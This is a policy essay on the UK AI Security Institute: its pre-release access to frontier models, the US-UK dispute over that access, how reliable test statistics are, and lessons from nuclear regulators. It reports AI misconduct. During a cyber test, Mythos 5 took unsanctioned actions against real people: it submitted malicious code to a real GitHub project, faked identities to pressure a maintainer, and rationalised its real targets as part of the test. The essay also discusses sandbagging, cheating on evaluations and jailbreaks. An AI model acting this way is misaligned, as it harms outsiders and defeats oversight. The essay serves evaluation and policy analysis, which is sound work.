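Some of this access was extensive. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that AISI ran a cyber evaluation on Mythos 5 in July 2026 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The same month, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies run internally. In return for access, companies get free expert help with their safeguards.

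But AISI may not get a model very early. Around 9 September the Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week". OpenAI released the model that month, so at least some of the testing probably took place within days of the release. A developer can tighten a filter in that time but can hardly retrain a model.

The record is also uneven between companies. AISI's list includes no pre-release test of a model from Meta or xAI, although AISI does not publish all its work. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, but engagement could mean only a meeting.

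ITPro called Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release. Other developers may have withheld models from AISI earlier, if the claims that worried the Commons science committee in 2024 were right.

### From the export controls to the October announcement

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, American officials had found a way around the models' safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those who worked for American AI companies, and Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks. On 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 could go on wider release, but at first only approved American organisations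 got Mythos 5 back. AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 in July, so the controls did not shut it out for long.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had no access to the model. A British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. The newspaper had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean.

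AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes what appears to be the same letter, in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had access.

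De Zoete also defended the voluntary system, writing that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" and pointing to GPT-6 Astra. Ministers can judge how fast AI is improving from a good sample of models, but they cannot judge from it whether the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and another unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners. The next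 day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and the companies would not comment.

The request probably existed, given three anonymous sources, at least two of them officials of different governments. It is less clear how it worked. The American official called it the policy for "every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. American testers may have finished with that model first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. Anthropic has not said that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, and Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have complied.

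On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and developers, including a gathering King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland.

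This confirmation was weaker than it sounded. The request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named comes from Google. AISI's list of its work up to 26 October includes no evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By the time of the second report, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

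When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the access arrangement was, he said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

AISI and Anthropic kept working together on an older model during these weeks. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. AISI described changes to the security of its test environment, and then both organisations published analyses on 23 October. An incident like this gives a developer fair reason to ask how safely an outsider will handle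 its next model, and it would still have that reason if the law required it to share the model.

### What a power to demand access would have changed

If Parliament had already let AISI, or a regulator acting for it, demand any frontier model before release, the effect would depend on why AISI lacked access to the model.

A legal power to require access would work best against a company that did not want to share. AISI could set a date and specify a version with reduced safeguards, and the regulator could fine a developer that refused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have customers in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so they could not easily ignore a fine. The power would also reassure a company willing to share but worried about losing time to a rival, because the rival would have to wait for the same tests.

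A British order would achieve much less if the US government told the company not to comply. The US export controls in June were binding, and an American company that broke such controls to satisfy AISI could face penalties at home. The September measure was reportedly only a request. Anthropic might have replied that British law left it no choice, but the White House could then have imposed new export controls.

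Britain has had a similar problem with electronic evidence. American law stopped technology companies from giving the content of messages directly to British police, even when a British order required it, and British legislation alone could not change that. An agreement between the two governments, signed in 2019 and in force since 2022, lets American companies answer British orders in serious criminal cases. A comparable agreement on model testing would give AISI a firmer basis for access than a minister's conversations, although either government could end it.

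A company can also avoid a British law by keeping a model out of Britain. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law covering only models on the British market would not have applied to it. Parliament could instead require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test all its frontier models. Anthropic would then have risked its whole British business by refusing a test of Mythos 5.1. But enforcing the rule might cut British firms and public services off from the company's other products, and the more they relied on those products, the less believable the threat of enforcement would be.

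The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks, but it got access to Mythos later than Britain did. In April 2026, after AISI had tested Mythos Preview, Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. In late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

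This is an imperfect test of whether legal powers secure access. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models until August, and it described ENISA's access as the result of "constructive engagement" with the company. A formal demand might have secured access to Mythos 5 sooner. For Mythos 5.1, the Commission would first have had to show that European law applied to a model offered only to American organisations.

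### The warnings of July 2026

Two months before AISI missed out on Mythos 5.1, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". The committee asked the government for a clearer strategy on technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The day before the committee's report came out, Oxford researchers gave MPs much the same message, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They cited the June export controls to show how quickly a decision abroad could cut off access to a model. They also pointed out that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. Amro Awad, an engineering professor, said that foreign cloud companies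 operate most of the British servers, so those companies or their governments could make the machines unusable. A testing institute needs computers as well as models, so AISI's priority access to publicly funded machines is more valuable than it looks in a budget.

The researchers proposed that Britain develop advanced AI with other middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN and Airbus. The partners could let AISI test the resulting models without asking the US government. But building competitive models would probably take years. British companies would keep buying American models in the meantime, and AISI would still need to know how dangerous those were.

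### Work that does not need early access

If developers stopped sharing models early, AISI could still test many closed models on the day of release, as any customer can. It would normally have to break the safeguards first, and criminals could use the model while AISI tested it. The developer could still fix a weakness, because a closed model runs on computers that the developer controls. AISI could not test a model like Mythos 5.1 this way, because only selected organisations could use it.

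AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which it can download, change and run without the developer watching. In October 2026 it published a study on whether removing dangerous biology from the training data could make open-weight protein models safer. AISI found that this worked and did little harm to the models' other abilities, but that further training might undo the effect.

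AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute that tested only open models would learn of a dangerous ability months late, when anyone could already download a model that had it. Testing closed models on release would preserve most of the warning time. If a new closed model can break into a company's network, defenders may have around half a year before an open model can do the same.

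AISI can also help people who use AI or have to defend themselves against it, and this work can start with models already on sale. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, on how defenders can use advanced models, and has used such models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had found and dealt with more than a thousand vulnerabilities with the help of frontier AI. A separate monitoring service had cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

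Cavanaugh and Camilleri would make such work a larger part of AISI's job. In November 2026, they argued for a "second act" in which AISI would support Britain's AI assurance industry, which has 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right help.

AISI would develop its Inspect software into a common standard, so new firms would not have to build their own tools. It would also help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testers in other industries, could then certify the firms that met those requirements. A water company buying an AI system could choose an evaluator from the list of certified firms.

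Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to lead research on subjects that other bodies have neglected, including verification, which they describe as underdeveloped, and how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. AISI could work on both with ARIA. They think other countries might trust AISI's results more because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

The assurance work would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and it would compete with testing for scarce staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these staff and say that AISI should not become a research funder. AISI already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which had chosen 60 projects by February 2026 and raised £27 million with its partners.

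Their plan is meant to make AISI's access to models less important, but it also depends on that access. Evaluators would adopt AISI's methods because its staff know how the newest models behave and which safeguards fail. If AISI saw those models only after its customers did, private firms with better access would have less reason to adopt its methods.

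## What test results can and cannot tell a regulator

A regulator with access to new models could test them, but it would also need results strong enough to defend its decisions on appeal. Developers and ministers, the main users of AISI's results so far, can act on weaker evidence.

### What the tests have found

AISI's findings have led developers to repair their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, AISI's testers looked for ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI used their reports to strengthen those safeguards. A single working attack is enough for this kind of repair, because the developer can reproduce it and fix the weakness without anyone agreeing on how often it would succeed. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings also help companies take account of risk when they release models.

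In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of two years of tests. It reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. A universal jailbreak is one technique that makes a model answer many kinds of request it should refuse. In a test concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. In a similar test of another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique.

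The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That description was generous, because AISI did not name the two systems, which may come from different developers, and it found that simple, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them.

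A regulator could use such comparisons to show that one developer is far behind another. They would be harder to turn into a release condition, such as a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand attack, because the time depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that passed in January might have failed in March with the same safeguards.

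AISI's best-known cyber results come from The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in development). AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026 that this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

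The test conditions favoured Mythos Preview. It started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes, in each attempt. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### What ten attempts can prove

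A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%, because ten attempts are too few to rule out good or bad luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well.

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower rate, a model would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The table applies the same method to other results, the last two of which are hypothetical.

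| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

If ministers banned the release of any model that could complete the attack at least half the time, neither of AISI's results for Mythos Preview would show whether the ban applied to it, because both intervals include 50%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would be enough to clear a model, but sixty would leave a little doubt that the ban applied, since the lower end of that interval is 49.7%.

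Ten attempts are also too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split their nine successes with a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the model had improved.

Ministers could instead set the limit at a single success, and the width of the interval would then matter much less. Three successes prove that the model can complete the attack under AISI's conditions, and an attacker can keep trying. Even if the true rate were only 7%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

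But if a single success is enough to fail a model, the verdict depends on how many attempts the tester makes. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail a test of ten attempts about 10% of the time and a test of 300 attempts about 95% of the time. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, or a developer could pass by arranging a short test.

Showing that a failure is rare takes far more test runs than showing that it can happen. Suppose a developer must show, with 95% confidence, that its safeguards fail less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 runs. The developer therefore needs 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the developer needs 473 runs in total.

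Running The Last Ones 300 times at the full budget would use 30 billion tokens. Short questions take much less compute to repeat. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Even a failure rate below 1% may be too high for a model with millions of users. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

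These figures hold only if one run's result does not affect the next and the test resembles what the model will face. A regulator learns little about other questions from three hundred rewordings of one question, and real attackers look for the wording that works. Ten attempts on one simulated network measure a model's skill only on that network. For larger sets of tasks, AISI calculates its margin of error from the differences between tasks, which is more informative about other tasks of the same kind.

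On appeal, the outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof. If the limit is 50% and the result is 3 of 10, a regulator that had to prove the model was over the limit would lose, but so would a developer that had to prove its model was under it.

A developer's lawyers would also challenge the method. The trade publication Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. If a model failed one institute's test but would pass the other's, a judge would want to know why the regulator had chosen the first.

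### How the computing budget changes the answer

A score also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. In earlier work with the testing firm Irregular, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

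AISI often summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. For the newest models in the July study, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

If the law barred models with a horizon above eight hours, the same model would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one. The higher estimate is also less certain. In May, AISI's longest task of this kind took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task AISI had tested directly.

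The regulator would have to set a budget for the test along with the limit, and the right budget depends on whom it wants to guard against. A foreign intelligence service can spend more than a petty criminal. As tokens get cheaper, the criminal can afford more of them, so a model that legitimately passed the test could become more dangerous even if its developer didn't change it.

AISI now tests models at several token budgets and looks for the point at which more tokens stop helping. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. This matters most for new models, which gain more from a larger budget than older ones did. The usual budget is sometimes enough, though. On a public test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within it.

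### When a model recognises the test

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly. By December 2025, AISI had not caught a model sandbagging without being told to. This is only mildly reassuring, because AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

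A model may also find clues about where it is. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite AISI's precautions.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a skill it lacks. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may lack the skill they wanted to measure. AISI staff explain in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that pass rates, the main statistic in its pre-deployment tests, do not show how a model got its result. Two models with the same pass rate can differ in how often they disrupt other systems or misreport their progress. Software bugs can also distort the rate. Somebody therefore has to read the test transcripts, and a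 regulator that expected an appeal would need to keep them.

Once testers have ruled out cheating and bugs, evidence that a model can do something dangerous is firmer than evidence that it cannot. A model can deliberately fail a test that asks it to break into a network, but it cannot pass without the ability to do so.

### From capability to harm

Even a sound measurement of a model's capability leaves out much of what determines harm. Someone must want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards, act on its answers and overcome any defences the target has. AISI notes that even when a model answers a forbidden question, the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it.

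Studies with human volunteers come closer to measuring harm. AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

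Someone with feasible instructions is still several steps from having a weapon. AISI also reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't establish that using the model more caused the success, since more motivated volunteers may have asked it more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway.

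In cyber testing, AISI recorded 3 successes in 10 for both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview that it tested. Yet Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of benchmarks. A regulator that banned only one of the two models could not have justified the choice by their capability scores alone. It would have needed another reason, such as the allowed model having stronger safeguards or fewer users.

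### AISI's own incident in July 2026

In July 2026 one of AISI's cyber tests was itself dangerous. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

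The most serious action was Mythos 5's failed attack on the GitHub project. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people, and one left material online that later agents found and used. AISI found no real harm from the incident but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

This was an important finding about the models, but it was hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is greater because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so their runs were not independent.

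Five of the models never did this in a combined 44 runs. Even if all five were equally likely to do it, 44 runs could rule out only rates above about 7%.

In some runs, a mistake in the test's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the problem without going beyond the task. AISI thinks the mistake may have encouraged the behaviour but does not fully explain it, because an agent sometimes did the same with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

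AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the test. The model also attacked frequently in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, it attacked just as often after the researchers rewrote its summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

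Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% is much higher than the rate in AISI's test because every replay started from a point that the model had reached in only one run. The replays show how the models differ in that situation, but not how often Mythos 5 would get into it.

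XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. Repeating the test could not settle this, because the models would behave well in either case. A regulator would need evidence from a setting that the model took to be real, such as records of how it behaves at work inside the company.

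Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible for a regulator too, because a model that finds excuses to treat real people as imaginary could do the same outside a test.

The incident is easier to interpret as an example of the risk that testing creates. AISI had deliberately given the agents the internet access a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

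During private tests, Anthropic's models reached real companies because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed evaluations. A regulator that relied on those tests would have gone without them for about two months. A law that sets a deadline for release decisions should therefore specify what happens if the laboratory has to stop work.

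### Dangers before release

A test just before release comes too late for some dangers. Developers use their most capable models internally for months, often with wide access to company systems and fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The Hugging Face attack, for example, resulted from an internal test. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI wrote that risks were emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

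AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were accurate for the checkpoint it had, but within weeks a newer checkpoint could do more than those results indicated. A regulator would have to decide how much a developer may change a model before the model needs another test.

Testing the finished model does not show what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether anyone was watching them. To find out, a regulator would need the developer to share incident reports and logs of what the agents did, and to allow checks on its internal monitoring. AISI wants to help companies develop better practices in this area but says it is not trying to make them compulsory.

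### Evidence for a closer look and evidence for a ban

A closer look takes some of a developer's time and requires it to disclose confidential information, but the regulator can drop the matter if the first finding turns out to be wrong. The regulator can therefore investigate further on the basis of a single success, a broken safeguard or a strange episode in a simulation. A ban is much more burdensome and needs evidence that the model would probably do serious harm in the form in which people would use it. The table applies this distinction to results like AISI's.

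| Finding | Reasonable next step | What a ban would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts | More attempts, larger budgets and a test with defenders | Success against realistic defences, and proof that attackers could get past the safeguards |
| An expert breaks the safeguards in 10 minutes | A repair and a new test before release | Evidence that the answers are accurate and would help someone cause serious harm |
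| An agent attacks outsiders during a test | Inspection of the developer's logs and limits on the agent's access | The same behaviour in other, correctly designed tasks, with the normal safeguards on |

A regulator could order a short pause instead of a ban while a developer repairs a serious weakness or a second laboratory repeats a test. The pause should have an end date, because the regulator could otherwise cite the need for "more research" to keep a model off the market indefinitely without having to justify a ban.

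Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. A regulator should therefore rely on tests run without safeguards, and would be justified in postponing the release on evidence too weak to ban a closed model.

Some of the missing cyber evidence may come from the next tests by AISI, which is building simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. If a model repeatedly took over one of these networks with its release safeguards on, a regulator would have a much stronger case for keeping the model off the market than it would from 3 successes in 10 attempts against an undefended network.

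## What nuclear, workplace and food regulators show about joining or separating research

In regulating dangerous industries, governments have already tried most of the arrangements now proposed for AI. The table shows four cases in which legislators joined research to regulation or kept the two apart.

| Case | Who does the research | Who decides | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | An office inside the regulator, which buys much of its work from government laboratories | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Joined; Congress took promotion away in 1974 |
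| Nuclear power in France | An expert institute until 2024, the regulator since then | The nuclear regulator | Separate, then joined in 2025 |
| Workplace health in the United States | NIOSH, a research institute | OSHA, a regulator | Separate since 1970 |
| Food safety in the European Union | The European Food Safety Authority, which mostly assesses other people's studies | The European Commission and the member states | Separate since 2002 |

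### Promotion and regulation in one agency

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) helped companies develop nuclear power and licensed the reactors they built. It paid for new designs, owned the laboratories that tested them, and then judged whether the designs were safe.

Safety research suffered because the AEC division that developed reactors also controlled the research budget. Its managers prioritized the breeder reactor, a future design that would produce more fuel than it used, over questions about the plants companies were already building. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might fail to reach an overheated core. At public hearings over the next two years, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assurances about the cooling systems.

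In June 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) described the plan to break up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a response to "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between regulating an industry and developing technology for it. The senators also had a second reason, because during the energy crisis the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, with the AEC's laboratories as its core. The conflict of interest alone might not have persuaded Congress to act so soon.

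Congress passed the law that October. The national laboratories and the job of promoting nuclear power went to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

### Why the new regulator kept some research

The U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* set up an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC and moved some of the AEC's staff there to carry out "confirmatory assessment", rather than leaving all the research with the laboratories.

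In confirmatory research, a regulator checks the safety case a company has already made. Suppose a company calculates that its fuel will stay below about 1,200°C if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The company has to do and defend that calculation, but the regulator's researchers might heat fuel rods in a test rig and put the results into their own computer model to see whether they get a similar temperature. If they don't, the licensing staff can demand a better analysis or a change to the plant. The regulator does not design the reactor or try to make it cheaper.

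Congress stated in the act that the split should leave both new agencies with adequate technical resources. Without its own researchers, the NRC would have had to trust either the companies it regulated or the laboratories, which now belonged to the agency that promoted nuclear power. The NRC still needed the laboratories' equipment, so Congress required the energy agency to supply the research the NRC requested, at the NRC's expense, and to give NRC staff access to the facilities.

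Inside the NRC, reactor licensing and research became separate offices. The commissioners appointed a director for each, who could report directly to them. The licensing office could recommend research but did not run the experiments.

Congress thus treated combining regulation with promotion very differently from combining it with research. An agency that promotes a technology succeeds when companies build it, so its staff have a reason to play down dangers. Scientists who test a technology for a regulator gain nothing from its success. They may become attached to their own methods, but this conflict is milder, and outside reviewers can help reduce it.

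In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC after the split. The NRC had also not changed its priorities enough in response to research that pointed towards this kind of accident. A large study that the AEC began and the NRC published in 1975 had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which licensing had concentrated.

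The American case is a good reason not to put AI testers under people whose job is to help the industry grow. The EU AI Office's safety unit works alongside units that promote AI, and AISI is in the department responsible for the government's AI strategy. But the case doesn't count against giving an AI regulator its own scientists, since Congress thought the NRC needed them.

Confirmatory research would be harder to copy. The state had invented nuclear power and already owned the test reactors, while AI companies own the models that an institute wants to test. The NRC also has a detailed safety case to check, because anyone who wants to build a reactor must apply for a licence, whereas AISI usually has to decide for itself which dangers to look for. If a law required developers to submit a safety case, an institute could repeat the most important tests in it and spend the rest of its time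 on dangers the developer had left out.

### France puts its experts inside the regulator

Until the end of 2024, France had a nuclear regulator, ASN, with about 500 staff, and a separate expert institute, IRSN, with more than three times as many. When an operator such as EDF applied to change or restart a reactor, ASN could ask IRSN for an opinion. IRSN's engineers based it on the operator's documents, which they reviewed, and on their own research. IRSN normally published its opinion, and ASN made the decision.

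The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, said this system had developed over a long history and had an international reputation for technical quality, independence and openness to the public. It added that the two bodies talked to each other constantly despite their separation. Unlike the AEC, neither body had a record of failure that forced a change.

The reason for the merger was a growing workload. President Emmanuel Macron had announced a programme of new reactors in 2022, and EDF wanted to run its old ones for longer. Early in 2023 the government proposed merging the two bodies by amending a bill to speed up nuclear construction, which according to the Sénat took everyone by surprise. The lower house rejected the merger in March. According to a newspaper headline from the time, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*, deputies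 denounced the government's "unpreparedness".

The government tried again with a separate bill, and deputies approved the merger a year after rejecting it. The French Parliament's *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24 relative à l'organisation de la gouvernance* (2024) brought the merger into effect on 1 January 2025. The new authority, ASNR, took over inspection, licensing, expert assessment and research.

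In its last annual report, ASN (2024) argued that good decisions depended on research, specialist expertise and inspection, which the old system split between two organisations. It said that a single authority would handle the industry's "unprecedented" revival better, in both safety and pace of work. A single body can also move engineers to the most urgent reactor, and it can start research years before a decision depends on it, because the managers who direct the research also know which decisions are coming.

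Opponents of merging ASN with IRSN thought the experts would lose their independence. The CGT union's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* argued that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. It said other countries recognised this principle, especially for health and environmental risks.

Under the old system, if IRSN recommended a repair and ASN did not order it, anyone could compare the two documents and ask why. In a merged authority, the engineer works under the same chairman as the decision-maker who wants to close the file, and the two may settle their disagreement before either has written anything down.

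Legislators tried to address this with rules inside the authority. Sénat's *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2024), the upper house's February version of the bill, required ASNR to write conflict-of-interest rules that also covered its research and expert work. If ASNR used its own experts on a case, it had to distinguish the person responsible for their assessment from those who prepared and made the decision.

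That protection is fairly weak. The people who make the decision cannot also sign the technical opinion, but they may still control the signatory's promotion and budget. Much also depends on how ASNR writes its rules. ANCCLI (2024), which represents the local committees that inform people living near nuclear sites, wanted an outside commission to check those rules. The commission would have kept the expert work and the preparation of decisions open to the public, and it would have regularly questioned the industry and local groups.

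Requiring the regulator to publish the experts' opinion before the decision would protect the experts better than a rule about who signs which document. Outsiders could then see any disagreement, much as they could when IRSN was separate.

ASNR was not quite two years old in December 2026. A new reactor takes many years to license and build, so nobody can yet tell whether the merger has made French decisions better, or even faster. The best early evidence would come from comparing how often ASN departed from IRSN's advice with how often ASNR departs from its own experts' advice. If recorded disagreements almost vanished, experts and decision-makers might be understanding each other better, or the experts might have stopped voicing their objections.

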